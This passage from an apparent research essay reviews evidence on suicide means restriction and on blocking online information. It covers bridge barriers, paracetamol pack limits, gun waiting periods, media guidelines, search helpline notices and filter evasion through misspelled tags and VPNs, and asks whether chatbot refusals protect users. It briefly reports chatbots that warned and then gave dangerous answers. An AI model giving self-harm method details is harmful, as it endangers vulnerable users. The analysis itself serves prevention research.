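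Other results are less encouraging. Steeg and colleagues describe a review in which five of six studies found that hospital admissions had fallen, by between 11% and 31%. The review's evidence on deaths was mixed, and most of its studies followed people for only a year or two. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* reports that researchers did not see the same benefits in Scotland as in England and Wales, although the same law applies there. Scotland has about a tenth of the population, so an effect on deaths would be harder to detect, but two Scottish studies that Buckley and Gunnell mention found no change at all. Scottish hospitals still admit about 5,800 people a year for paracetamol poisoning, some of it accidental, according to *Still dealing with paracetamol overdoses*.

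### Did the law cause the fall?

The main dispute is whether deaths would have fallen without the law. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) examined about 2,200 deaths in England and Wales between 1993 and 2004. It fitted one trend line to the years before the law and another to the years after, then tested whether the level or the slope differed. The level dropped abruptly when the law came in, by 2.69 deaths per million people, from a peak of 8.8 per million in 1997. The slope did not change significantly.

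Morgan and colleagues then compared the fall in paracetamol deaths with trends in four other groups: deaths involving another painkiller, antidepressants, or medicines that combine paracetamol with another drug, and suicides that did not involve drugs. Deaths involving antidepressants and the other painkiller had fallen much as paracetamol deaths had. The researchers concluded that there was little evidence that the law had reduced paracetamol deaths beyond this wider decline.

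Buckley and Gunnell replied in the same journal that readers might well be puzzled to see a 27% fall in average annual deaths, from 212 to 154, treated as little evidence of an effect. The law had also limited packs of the second painkiller, so an effective law should have produced a similar fall in deaths from it. Doctors had been changing which antidepressants they prescribed, which could explain the fall in antidepressant deaths. Some deaths attributed to combination medicines probably also involved ordinary paracetamol. Failing to rule out chance also does not show that the law had no effect.

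The reply needs a different explanation for each comparison, which makes it less convincing than a single explanation would be. But the detailed results in Morgan and colleagues' paper support the law more than their conclusion does. At the time of the change, paracetamol deaths fell more sharply than deaths from combination medicines and suicides without drugs. Two other comparisons fell about as sharply as paracetamol deaths, but one of them was under the same law, so the case against the law rests largely on the other, antidepressants.

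In the longer follow-up, suicides with paracetamol fell by 40% while suicides by other methods barely changed, so a general decline in suicide can't explain the drop. However, Lim and colleagues note that deaths from other medicines and poisons also decreased. A decline in fatal poisoning as a whole could still account for some of the 40%.

The law probably prevented some deaths, but fewer than the 40% figure suggests. Buckley and Gunnell think the effect was much smaller than people had hoped, and they blame poor implementation more than the idea. Ireland's 2001 law was stricter, with smaller packs and a limit of one pack per transaction. Calls to the national poisons center suggested that overdoses became smaller over the next two years, but the calls don't show whether deaths fell.

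Some limits of this sort have worked even less well. InSight+ (2025) reports that after Australia restricted one form of paracetamol, poisonings with it did not fall and poisonings with other drugs rose.

### How much weak obstacles can do

British regulators withdrew another painkiller in stages between 2005 and 2007, and the results give the clearest measure of how much less a partial restriction achieves. Lim and colleagues report that suicides with that drug in England and Wales fell by 96% (a rate ratio of 0.04), compared with 40% (0.60) for paracetamol after pack limits made it slightly harder to buy in quantity. The two drugs differ in other ways, and some of each fall may have had other causes, but both measures were taken in the same country within about a decade.

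The evidence mainly shows that strong obstacles work. Results for weak ones are much less consistent, ranging from no visible effect for the spikes to a probable but disputed reduction in deaths for the pack limits. The pooled ratio of 0.09 therefore can't be used to defend a chatbot that refuses once and then complies. But an obstacle doesn't have to stop determined people to be useful, because the pack limits probably saved lives even though nearly half of the overdose patients in the London study had bought more than the law intended.

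The pack limits also suggest that the main example in the previous section was optimistic. The safeguard in that example kept the harmful response from 84% of users, before allowing for substitution, whereas the pack limits cut deaths by at most 40%. The lower figure is the better guide to harm prevented because it gives more weight to the people at greatest risk, while the 84% counts every user equally.

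Even 40% may be too high for a refusal, because pack limits can protect people by reducing the number of tablets in the house weeks before a crisis begins. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* reports that most people in earlier interview studies had planned their overdose only very briefly, and many took tablets they already had. With fewer tablets at home, a person in crisis would have to go out and buy more. A chatbot refuses only when asked, and the user can immediately ask again.

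## Whether people wait, return or switch to another method

The usual objection to bridge fences and limits on medication pack sizes is that they only postpone deaths, because people who want to die will return later or use another method. Counting deaths at one bridge or from one drug can't show whether this is true, because the same people may have died later, elsewhere or by another method.

An obstacle saves a life if the crisis passes before the person tries again, if the person had only one method in mind and doesn't look for another, or if the person switches to another method and survives the attempt. The evidence for each of these is different, and some of it is much weaker than the rest.

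### How quickly people act

For *Characteristics of Impulsive Suicide Attempts and Attempters*, Simon, Swann and colleagues (2001) interviewed 153 people aged 13 to 34 in Houston, Texas, who had survived a nearly fatal attempt. When asked how much time had passed between the decision and the attempt, 24% said less than five minutes. Another 47% said an hour or less, according to *When?*, a page from Harvard's Means Matter project, so about seven in ten acted within an hour.

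For *The Duration of the Suicidal Process* (2009), Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues interviewed 82 patients at a hospital in Innsbruck, Austria, within three days of a suicide attempt. Of these patients, 74% had acted within ten minutes of deciding to, and 48% had acted within ten minutes of first thinking of suicide in that crisis. A smaller group had been thinking about suicide for at least a day.

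Interviews elsewhere produced broadly similar answers. In *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues found a median of 30 minutes among survivors in India, with the middle half of the answers between five minutes and two hours. ScienceAlert describes a study in which the answers formed two clusters, one under five minutes and the other over three hours. The friction argument is weaker for people in the second cluster, since a small delay seems less likely to stop someone who has already been considering suicide for hours.

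All these figures depend on memory, and Deisenhammer and colleagues warn that people who have survived an attempt may play down or exaggerate what they did. Researchers can interview only survivors, and people who die may have planned for longer. In Innsbruck, the patients who took more than ten minutes averaged 17.2 on a scale of suicidal intent, compared with 13.1 for the others. *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide* treats it as well established that people who die by suicide have premeditated for weeks, months or even years.

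Simon and colleagues, however, expected 24% to be an underestimate for fatal attempts, because earlier studies of people who died had often classed most of the deaths as impulsive. In their own sample, people who acted within five minutes had injuries about as severe as everyone else's. Means Matter also reports that a third of young people who died by suicide had faced a crisis, such as an argument or a breakup, in the previous 24 hours. That doesn't rule out months of planning beforehand.

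Part of this disagreement is about what counts as planning. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* examined people who had thought about suicide but never acted on those thoughts. Of those who said they had never made a plan, 65% had thought of a method and 29% had made preparations. In *Factors prompting and deterring suicides on the roads*, 44% of the survey participants who had made such an attempt called it impulsive, opportunistic or unreflective, but three of the seven people interviewed in depth had lived with suicidal thoughts for years. One student in *The Impact of Attempted Suicide on Young Adults* described attempts that had "months of build-up" and then happened when an opportunity came.

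A sudden decision to attempt suicide can follow a long period of planning. Simon and colleagues accept that some of their participants may have worked out how they would do it long before they decided to. This weakens the case for chatbot safeguards more than the case for bridge barriers, because a barrier is still there during the crisis, whereas someone who looked up the information weeks earlier has no reason to ask a chatbot then.

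The argument from timing also has a more basic gap, because a person who acts ten minutes after the first thought of suicide shows how fast a crisis can lead to an attempt, but not how fast it would have passed if something had interrupted it. Interviews about ambivalence come a little closer to showing that. In *Exploring the ambivalence model of suicidality among Iranian patients*, 12 of 15 survivors described a sudden decision, often made while they still had doubts. This suggests that an interruption could have led some of them to decide against an attempt, but only evidence from people who were interrupted can show whether that decision would have lasted.

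### Whether people who are stopped try again

The best-known evidence is Richard Seiden's *Where Are They Now?* (1978), which followed up 515 people who were stopped from jumping from the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes, and the rest had died by suicide or other violent causes.

Supporters of barriers rely heavily on this result, which refutes the idea that people who are stopped will inevitably die by suicide. It is weaker evidence that an obstacle alone would have saved them, because another person intervened in each case. That intervention may have led to treatment, or at least meant that someone else knew about the danger. The people who hesitated long enough for somebody to reach them may also have been less determined than those who died.

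Follow-ups of people who survived an attempt are more worrying. Deisenhammer and colleagues cite research in which 2% died by suicide within a year, with the highest risk in the first six months. *Preventing suicide*, a guide for families, gives a range of 1–2% for the first year and 10–20% for later years, but it doesn't identify the studies, so the upper end deserves little weight. Even 1% in a year is more than 60 times the overall US rate of about 15 per 100,000.

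Many people also survive several attempts. Two thirds of the Innsbruck patients had attempted suicide before, although repeated attempts are more common in a hospital sample than among everyone who has ever attempted suicide. In *Aborted Suicide Attempts*, a study of 135 psychiatric inpatients, more than half had begun an attempt and stopped. These patients were nearly twice as likely as the others to have made an actual attempt, so stopping once does not show that a person is out of danger.

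In *Methodologies Employed in Economic Evaluation of Suicide Prevention Interventions*, Ryen and Vimefall (2025) describe a later suicide attempt as substitution over time. They warn that researchers who ignore it may overestimate what an intervention achieves, particularly if the intervention leaves the underlying problem untreated. A chatbot refusal leaves that problem untreated unless it leads the person to help.

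Someone who survives a crisis and dies by suicide ten years later has still benefited from ten more years of life, during which treatment or a change in circumstances might have helped. Most of the people in these follow-ups did not die by suicide. The evidence on return is therefore fairly favorable to obstacles in general, though an obstacle may have to work again in the next crisis.

### What delay does by itself

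Some American states make people wait, typically for several days, between buying a handgun and collecting it. Buyers don't have to explain why they want the gun, and those who still want it after the wait can collect it if they may legally own one. If waiting periods reduce suicide, the most likely reason is that some people no longer want to die when the wait is over. Waiting periods therefore test the effect of delay better than fences or bans, which keep a method out of reach indefinitely.

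Purtle and colleagues report that the research organization RAND reviewed studies of 18 kinds of firearm policy in 2023. Only two studies of waiting periods and suicide met its standards. RAND found moderate evidence that waiting periods reduce firearm suicides and limited evidence that they affect the total number of suicides.

The estimated effects of handgun waiting-period laws are modest. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (2017), estimated that the laws reduce firearm suicides by 7–11%, depending on which other factors the analysis controls for. Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) estimated a reduction of about 3% and found no significant increase in suicides by other methods.

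The limited evidence on total suicides doesn't mean that people switched methods. Firearms accounted for 53% of suicides in the United States in 2020, so a 3–11% fall in firearm suicides would lower the total by only about 2–6% even if nobody switched. A change that small is hard to detect in state statistics because the total also varies for many other reasons.

A stronger objection is that states don't adopt these laws at random. A state that introduces a waiting period may also introduce background checks or spend more on mental health care. A review described by Steeg and colleagues included one study comparing states that required background checks or waiting periods with states that did not. States with these laws had fewer firearm suicides, but the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. The study also combined the two kinds of law, so it can't isolate the effect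 of delay.

The average may also understate the effect on people whom a waiting period delays. The figures include people who already have a gun at home, and a waiting period does nothing for them. The reduction could be much greater than 11% among people who try to buy their first gun during a crisis, but these studies did not measure it.

Waiting periods therefore provide some evidence that delay alone can save lives, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot's delay can, because a waiting period lasts for days while a user can repeat a refused question within seconds.

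### Whether people have a second method in mind

Most people in the Houston study had apparently thought of only one method. Of the 149 who answered the question, 40 had considered another. But nothing had blocked their first choice, so we can't tell from their answers how many would have looked for an alternative if it had been blocked.

Researchers who calculate the costs and benefits of restrictions have to guess how many people will switch to another method. Ryen and Vimefall found three cost-benefit studies that estimated an effect on suicides. One assumed that everyone who was stopped would try another method, one assumed that a few people would, and the third assumed that no one would.

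A study of a barrier at the Golden Gate Bridge concluded that it would save lives at a cost of about $180,000 each, even if everyone it stopped attempted suicide another way. Some people would survive the other attempt, although the study assumed that 12–13% of those survivors would later die by suicide. A restriction could therefore reduce deaths without reducing attempts. However, it could also increase deaths if it pushed people toward something more dangerous.

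### What happened in Toronto

The Bloor Street Viaduct in Toronto is the best-known test of whether people go elsewhere, partly because the same research group reached different conclusions in two studies. The city finished a suicide barrier there in 2003. *Effect of a barrier at Bloor Street Viaduct on suicide rates* (Sinyor and Levitt, 2010) compared the nine years before construction with the first four years after it. *Did the suicide barrier work after all?* (Sinyor, Schaffer and colleagues, 2017) compared the 11 years before the barrier with the 11 years after it.

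| Suicides by jumping, per year | 1993–2001 | 2003–2007 | 1993–2003 | 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viaduct | 9.3 | 0 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
| Other bridges | 8.7 | 14.2 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Buildings | 38.5 | 42.7 | 38.1 | 41.2 |
| Total | 56.4 | 56.6 | 57.0 | 51.3 |

The first two columns of figures come from the earlier study and the last two from the later one.

After four years, the barrier seemed to have shifted deaths to other places rather than prevented them. The increase at other bridges was statistically significant, while the increase at buildings could have been chance. Sinyor and Levitt concluded that a barrier may not change the total when there are comparable bridges nearby. The University of Bristol reported on an accompanying editorial by Matthew Miller and David Gunnell, who had earlier defended Britain's limits on packs of painkillers. They wrote that means restriction "may not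 work everywhere", but that where it does, it may save more lives than other ways of preventing suicide.

After 11 years, the increase at other bridges had disappeared. Deaths from all the city's bridges had fallen from 18.8 to 10.0 a year, a decrease about as large as the one at the viaduct. Sinyor and colleagues concluded that the barrier had worked as intended.

The researchers looked at news coverage to explain the earlier rise. Local and national media published 207 articles about suicide and the viaduct in the years before and during construction, and some argued that people would find another way to die. Each additional article was associated with about 1% more suicides from bridges in the following year. The researchers suggest that the publicity temporarily raised deaths at other bridges and hid the benefit of the barrier.

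That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The same articles were also associated with slightly fewer suicides from buildings the following year, which a general effect of publicity wouldn't predict. The researchers tested several kinds of article against several kinds of death, so one or two of the associations could be due to chance.

The later result is less reassuring than its conclusion suggests. The total in the table fell by only 10%, from 57.0 to 51.3 a year, and the fall narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Suicides in Toronto by all other means fell by 16%, from 190.8 to 160.4 a year. If deaths from buildings had followed that wider decline, there would have been about 32 a year. There were 41, and the difference of nine is as large as the number of deaths the barrier prevented at the viaduct.

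Those nine deaths a year may not have been among people who would otherwise have gone to the viaduct. The growing city may have had more tall buildings, or the other methods may have become less common for unrelated reasons. But the barrier's estimated effect depends heavily on assumptions about what would have happened without it. Before adjusting for the wider decline, the later figures suggest that increases elsewhere offset about 40% of the deaths prevented at the viaduct, but after the adjustment, those increases could have offset all of them.

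### Other bridges

Purtle and colleagues cite a more favorable meta-analysis of several cities, in which suicides fell by 86% at sites with barriers and rose by 44% at nearby sites. Because the nearby sites had fewer deaths to begin with, suicides by jumping in those cities still fell by 28% overall (confidence interval 13% to 40%). Some people apparently went to another site, but many did not.

Other reviewers have reached different estimates of the rise in suicides at nearby sites. One analysis of seven studies, described by Steeg and colleagues, found a rate ratio of 1.46, with an interval from 0.84 to 2.54. The reviewers reported no significant increase, but the interval includes a more than twofold rise, so this is weak evidence against a large shift to nearby sites. *Cost-effectiveness of Installing Barriers at Bridge and Cliff Sites for Suicide Prevention* pooled more studies and found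 a ratio of 1.01, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.20. This result is stronger evidence against such a shift, although it doesn't cover people who went farther away or used another method.

In the Australian state of Victoria, a barrier ended the deaths at one bridge, where 95 people had died in the nine years before construction. *Structural intervention at one bridge decreases the overall jumping suicide rate* concluded that the benefit extended to the whole state. In its counts, however, deaths at places other than bridges rose from 93 before the barrier to 143 afterwards. Population growth could explain some of that increase, but it is large enough to matter to any estimate of the barrier's net effect.

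The evidence from the New Zealand bridge in the previous section, where deaths rose after the authorities removed a barrier, is also less clear on this question. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* reports that the total number of suicides by jumping in Auckland did not change when the authorities removed the barrier and later installed a new one. But the bridge had only about one death a year with the old barrier and three without it, so a change in the city's total would have been hard to detect.

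### Restricted poisons and the total suicide rate

Only a small share of suicides happen at bridges, so studies of them can't show much about switching between methods. Restrictions on common poisons affect far more people. The review by Lim and colleagues collected 62 evaluations of such restrictions from 26 countries, and is the source of some of the painkiller figures in the previous section. Purtle and colleagues report the review's results as median changes per 100,000 people.

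| Suicide rate | Median change | Middle half of results |
|---|---|---|
| By the restricted poison | −1.18 | −2.03 to −0.46 |
| By all methods | −0.09 | −2.22 to +1.65 |

Suicides by the restricted poison fell by 1.18 per 100,000, while all suicides fell by only 0.09. This gap doesn't show that other methods replaced more than nine tenths of the deaths prevented, because the total also depends on unemployment, alcohol use, mental health care and much else. If an economic crisis added 1.09 deaths per 100,000 while a restriction prevented 1.18, the total would fall by 0.09 even if nobody switched methods.

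The spread of the results makes this a realistic possibility. The middle half of the changes in the total spans 3.87 per 100,000, more than three times the typical effect on the restricted poison. With that much variation, a real fall of 1.18 could easily go undetected, and so could a real increase in other methods.

Subtracting one median from the other also doesn't give the typical amount of substitution, because the country with the median change in poisoning may not be the one with the median change in all suicides. To estimate substitution, researchers would have to calculate the change in other methods within each country and then compare the results.

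Steeg and colleagues report that after gas suppliers made domestic gas less poisonous, suicides by other methods rose in eight of 13 countries, by 24–66%, fell in two and did not change in three. They also report that after restrictions on pesticides, suicides by other methods mostly did not increase, although suicides by one other method rose in India and there were some longer-term increases in Taiwan.

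Lim and colleagues found no overall evidence that suicides by other methods increased across gas, pesticides and medicines. This is hard to reconcile with the results for gas, where eight of 13 were increases, unless other causes explain most of them. British unemployment may explain some of the increase in Britain, but it can't explain the increases in other countries, and some people probably did switch methods.

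Timing and comparison groups can help show whether a rise in the use of other methods comes from switching or from something else. If people switch, the rise should come soon after the restriction, mainly in the groups that had used the restricted method most, and there should be no similar rise in places without the restriction. The fall in total suicides after pesticide bans is still the strongest evidence that switching is incomplete, since some studies of the bans allowed for earlier trends.

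## Whether restricting information works like restricting objects

Every obstacle in the last two sections restricted access to a physical thing. A chatbot supplies only information, which is harder to restrict. British households could not get the old domestic gas back, but when a chatbot refuses a question, the answer is still on websites and in books, and anyone who finds it can copy it.

Distance also affects whether people look for an alternative. A person stopped by a fence on one bridge has to travel to another, and many apparently don't, whereas a person refused by a chatbot can open a search engine on the same phone. Many people might therefore switch sources of information even if few switch bridges.

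This is the main objection to using means restriction as evidence about chatbots, and it is a good one. How much it matters depends on how many users look for the information elsewhere after a refusal, and on whether having the information changes what people in a crisis do.

### What publicity does

The best-known evidence that information matters comes from Vienna. Suicides and attempts on the city's underground railway rose from 1984, while newspapers often ran sensational reports about them. In mid-1987, the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and asked journalists to report such deaths less or not at all. According to *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, suicides and attempts fell from 19 in the first half of that year to 3 in the second, and stayed low for years.

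The guidelines were introduced after a steep rise in suicides, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. One of the original analyses also found no significant association between clusters of suicides and media reports, which counts against the idea that the reports were causing them. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* points out that all the evidence comes from repeated studies of one railway by one group of researchers.

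Results from other countries are weaker. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) found only three studies that measured suicides before and after a country introduced guidelines. The pooled rate ratio was 0.97, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.11. Suicides fell most in Austria, mainly in regions where the guidelines' writers worked closely with journalists, while Canada's guidelines had less success. Such guidelines are usually voluntary, so they are also an imperfect safeguard. After countries introduced them, the share of news items that left out the suicide method rose by about a third.

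Studies of celebrity suicides give firmer evidence that media reports influence behavior. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies that compared the weeks before and after these reports. Total suicides rose by 13% (confidence interval 8% to 18%). When the reports named the method, suicides by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). General coverage of suicide had no visible effect, with a rate ratio of 1.002 for each additional article.

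The 13% figure is probably a little high. Three of the 14 studies behind it concern the same celebrity, and keeping only one of them lowers the figure to 10%. The pattern of results also suggests that some studies that found no effect were never published, though there is no similar sign for the 30% figure.

Learning about a method can't explain the whole increase. If suicides by the celebrity's method rose by 30% and nothing else changed, that method would have to account for about 43% of all suicides to raise the total by 13%. This is only a rough check, because the two figures come from different sets of studies. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues also suggest that some people identify with the person who died, and that heavy coverage can make suicide seem a more acceptable way to cope, and a chatbot that refuses to describe methods doesn't address either effect.

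### Whether a publicized method adds deaths

Information that changes only which suicide method people use might not change how many die. This seems to have happened in the United States after a publication recommended particular methods. A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* compared the year of publication with the year before. Suicides by one recommended method rose 30.8% and by another 5.4%, while the total did not change. Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues found much the same in one city, where use of a recommended method rose substantially but the overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

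The unchanged total is weak evidence that people merely switched methods, because the two national increases add up to only 274 deaths. That is less than 1% of the suicides in the United States in a recent year, too few to change the total noticeably.

Larger changes are more informative. *Suicide epidemics* (Thomas, Chang and Gunnell, 2011) examined three periods in which a new method spread quickly, the first involving domestic gas. The table gives the change in deaths per 100,000 people over each period.

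| Place and period | New method | Other methods | All suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, 1919–1935 | +5.1 | −2.2 | +2.9 |
| England and Wales, 1975–1992 | +2.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| Taiwan, 1999–2006 | +7.3 | +2.1 | +9.4 |

Switching to the new method can't explain most of the fall in deaths by other methods, even though the fall exactly cancels the rise in the middle row, as it would with complete substitution. The two changes happened mostly among different people. Among men, deaths by the new method rose by 3.7 per 100,000, while deaths by other methods fell by only 0.9. Among women, deaths by the new method rose by just 0.4, while deaths by other methods fell by 3.9.

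The Taiwanese figures are harder to interpret. Suicides there had been rising since 1992, seven years before the new method appeared, and they did not start rising faster when it did. Thomas and colleagues can't tell whether the method added deaths or replaced deaths that would have happened anyway, though they think replacement is less likely. Still, Taiwan is the case in which information probably mattered most. Researchers attribute the method's spread partly to extensive media and online coverage. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* describes interviews with people who had survived the same method, nearly all of whom had learned about it from the press.

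So information can change how people attempt suicide and probably, in some cases, how many die. But newspapers reach readers who weren't looking for a method, whereas a chatbot refuses someone who has already asked. The media studies therefore apply most directly to a chatbot that volunteers a method to a user who has only said they feel hopeless. They are much less relevant to a user who asks for a method outright. Attempts to make online material harder to reach provide better evidence about that user.

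### Helpline notices in search results

Since 2010, search engines have gradually added a box with a helpline's contact details to the results for queries about suicide. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019), in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, studied searches on Google and Bing in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed the box in all four places, but Bing showed it only in the United States and the United Kingdom, so the researchers could compare people who saw the box with people who didn't.

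They found no significant difference in what people searched for afterwards. In Taiwan, 61% of Google users and 64% of Bing users went on to search for methods. In Hong Kong, the figures were 36% and 26%. Even that ten-point gap could easily be chance, so the comparison was too small to detect a moderate effect in either direction.

People who clicked on the box were about as likely to make another suicide-related search later (38.6%) as people who didn't (40.1%). Most of those who clicked on the box (84%) also clicked on other links.

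The ordinary results still appear below the box, so it withholds nothing. Similarly, in the watchdog's test described in the first section, ChatGPT tended to give a warning and then the dangerous answer. The study gives reason to doubt that a warning alone changes what people look for, but it didn't test refusals.

The data also don't show whether people stopped searching or went elsewhere. About six in ten made no further suicide-related search that the researchers could see. Some of them may have called the helpline, since the number was on the screen. Cheng and Yom-Tov found that people whose first query used certain explicit phrases were less likely to search for methods over the next week, and suggest that these people may have found what they wanted or already harmed themselves. For the same reason, a user's silence after a chatbot refuses does not show that the refusal worked.

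The pages in the results seemed to matter more than the box. When a larger share of them discouraged suicide, people were more likely to search for prevention information later (a hazard ratio of 1.18). This is a correlation, and because search engines tailor results to the person searching, some of these people may have wanted help from the start. The researchers adjusted for the words in the first query, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

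Their data also suggest what a person would find after leaving a chatbot for a search engine. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong, most of the pages that Bing frequently showed for these queries discouraged suicide. In Taiwan, only 15% did, while 14% encouraged it or described methods in detail. People who switched would often find safer material than they had asked for, though not everywhere. Harmful pages also drew a disproportionate share of clicks in all four of these places except the United Kingdom.

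### Blocked tags and new spellings

Instagram tried something closer to a refusal. It blocked searches for some tags that promote eating disorders and put a content advisory on others. Users responded by misspelling the tags.

*Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* (2017) analyzed more than two million posts that Chancellor and colleagues had collected in late 2014. It identified 17 tags that Instagram had restricted and 672 altered spellings of them. Of the posts analyzed, 51% used an altered spelling and none of the original tags, so a filter for only the original tags would have missed them.

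This is good evidence that a community can get around a word filter, but not that half of users did. The researchers could collect posts only from people who kept posting, so they couldn't count those who gave up after the block or those who only searched and never posted.

People who search are the better comparison for chatbot users. They could find the hidden posts only if they knew a spelling that other members had invented. A 13-year-old who typed the ordinary word might not know any of these spellings, though an established member would know several. The block may therefore have worked best on newcomers, which would be a real benefit, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

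Some of those who moved may have ended up somewhere worse. Chancellor and colleagues reported in 2016 that posts with altered spellings showed more signs of self-harm and vulnerability. The block may have pushed people toward harsher material, or the most unwell people may have been the most determined to stay.

On TikTok, some tags that people use to evade restrictions appear mostly in connection with recovery. TikTok blocks at least one tag and sends users who search for it to mental health resources, according to *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024). The paper counted how often evasive tags appeared beside ordinary ones. One appeared 61 times, 55 of them beside a recovery tag. Another appeared 39 times, always beside a tag that people use to vent about their disorder and fewer than ten times beside the recovery tag. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) had GPT-4 summarize the descriptions of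 videos under evasive tags, and most of the summaries were about recovery.

Posters write their own descriptions and can label a harmful video as recovery. But if the descriptions are even roughly accurate, many people who evade these filters are trying to get better and want to talk to others who are. The filters then lead them to use the same sort of disguised tags as people who encourage one another to stay ill.

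### Age checks on pornography sites

Laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages provide the clearest data on people switching to other sources. More than 20 American states have passed such laws since 2023. The largest site complied, but its main competitor did not. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared Google searches in states that had passed a law with an estimate of what they would have been without one, based on searches in states that had not. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the compliant site were down 51%, and searches for its competitor were up 48.1%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a visitor appear to be in another state or country, were up 23.6%.

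The two percentages have different starting points, so they don't show that nearly everyone who left one site went to the other. Suppose the compliant site had 100 searches before the law and its competitor had 50. The first would lose 51 and the second would gain 24, leaving 27 unaccounted for. Some of the people making those searches would have stopped, while others would have used a VPN or gone to a smaller site. Lang and colleagues think total use probably fell.

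The more serious limitation is that these data don't distinguish children from adults, as the study's earlier version, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), acknowledges. An adult may move to a site without checks to avoid handing over identification, which tells us little about whether the law stops a 12-year-old.

Newer British data do cover children. By July 2025, British law required age checks on all pornography sites. For *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026), the communications regulator Ofcom used software to record which sites 701 children aged 8 to 14 visited over 28 days. Of these children, 8% opened a pornography site. Half of that group (4% of the total) opened only sites with age checks, and the other half opened at least one site without them.

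Nearly two thirds of visits lasted less than ten seconds, and Ofcom suggests that many children were moving from site to site looking for one they could get into. The children who reached unprotected sites spent an average of 14 minutes a month on them.

Not all the children in the first half were stopped by a check. Some may have opened a site by accident, since 38% of the children who visited pornography sites never arrived directly from a search engine. Others may have used a device that Ofcom wasn't tracking, or a VPN, which switches off the tracking software on an iPhone. The study also has no comparable survey from before the law, so it can't show how many children would have watched pornography without it.

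Five children who visited such sites took part in both this study and an earlier one. Together they visited Pornhub, the largest site, 122 times before it introduced checks and eight times afterwards, but four of the five visited more sites than before. In the first study, one 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub, for 26 minutes. In the second, he opened 25 sites and spent about an hour on them, including 25 minutes on one that had no age check. The checks changed where he watched but apparently did not reduce how much pornography he could see.

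Ofcom also left one child out of its averages because that child's use would have distorted them. This child made 1,441 visits to seven sites without checks and accounted for more than half of the time children in the study spent on pornography. As in the earlier mathematical model, a safeguard can stop a large share of users but a much smaller share of the exposure.

Traffic figures are harder to interpret. Pornhub reported a 77% fall in British visitors, according to the BBC's *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*. A security researcher told the BBC that some of the missing visitors were using VPNs and the rest had moved to sites without checks. The Ofcom data suggest that the claim about the rest is overstated, at least for children.

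If the British split applied to people who give up on a chatbot, about half of them would find the material elsewhere. In the mathematical model's main example, the safeguard would then protect about 42% of users instead of 59%. The comparison is loose, because a child who is curious about sex and a person in a suicidal crisis may keep looking for very different lengths of time.

The unprotected sites people moved to were probably worse in one respect, since they were breaking the law and might break other rules too. None of these studies compared the sites' content.

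How many people move to another source also depends on what they find next. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that a third of first-page Google results for general pornography searches in May 2026 led to sites without protections. On Bing in June, the share was 54%. If search engines ranked those sites lower, the same age checks would probably stop more children. Likewise, a chatbot's refusal protects more people when the search engine they try next shows them prevention pages.

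Children also stayed longer on sites that showed unblurred images before the age check. Ofcom's totals work out at about 37 seconds per visit on those sites, compared with 19 seconds on sites that showed nothing first. Ofcom thinks this was because the children expected to get in. A chatbot that refuses an explicit request but supplies related details may encourage users to persist in the same way.

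### How a chatbot differs from a search engine

A search engine points to pages written for a general audience. The reader has to choose among them, judge which are reliable and work out what applies. A chatbot can do that work and fit the answer to what the user has said about themselves. A refusal therefore withholds a tailored answer as well as the facts, and a web page is a poorer substitute for that answer than people assume when they object that the information is available elsewhere. This only partly answers the objection, because another chatbot is a much better substitute unless it refuses too.

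Tailoring also gives the safeguard more information to use. As far as Cheng and Yom-Tov could tell, search engines showed the helpline box in response to a fixed list of terms. A chatbot can consider the whole conversation, so it could recognize a worrying request that contains none of the usual words. However, most of the models Peart and colleagues tested did this poorly.

A chatbot also answers within seconds. Before chatbots, a person looking for the same information had to read several pages and might have come across a reason to stop while reading. A chatbot removes that friction, and a refusal puts some of it back. On this view, a refusal only has to keep the information from becoming much easier to find than it was ten years ago.

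But speed also helps the user who persists. A refusal delays them by only seconds, far less than a waiting period for a handgun, so it can hardly work through delay alone. It has to make the person give up or turn their attention to something other than the method.

The last and largest difference between a chatbot and a fence or a bottle of pills is that a chatbot can encourage or dissuade a person. Research on the media suggests that words can do both. Scotti Requena and colleagues cite studies in which stories about people who coped with a suicidal crisis reduced suicides and suicidal thinking. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who prepares to take his own life and is persuaded not to. In *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues analyzed 497 media items to see which kinds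 of report were associated with more suicides and which with fewer. Calls to a crisis line increased substantially after the rapper Logic released a song about it.

A refusal that continues the conversation may therefore do more good than the obstacle alone would. It resembles a partial fence on a bridge that gave other people time to intervene, except that the chatbot itself has to intervene. But an agreeable chatbot can also do harm even while withholding every dangerous fact, and means restriction has no equivalent to this harm.

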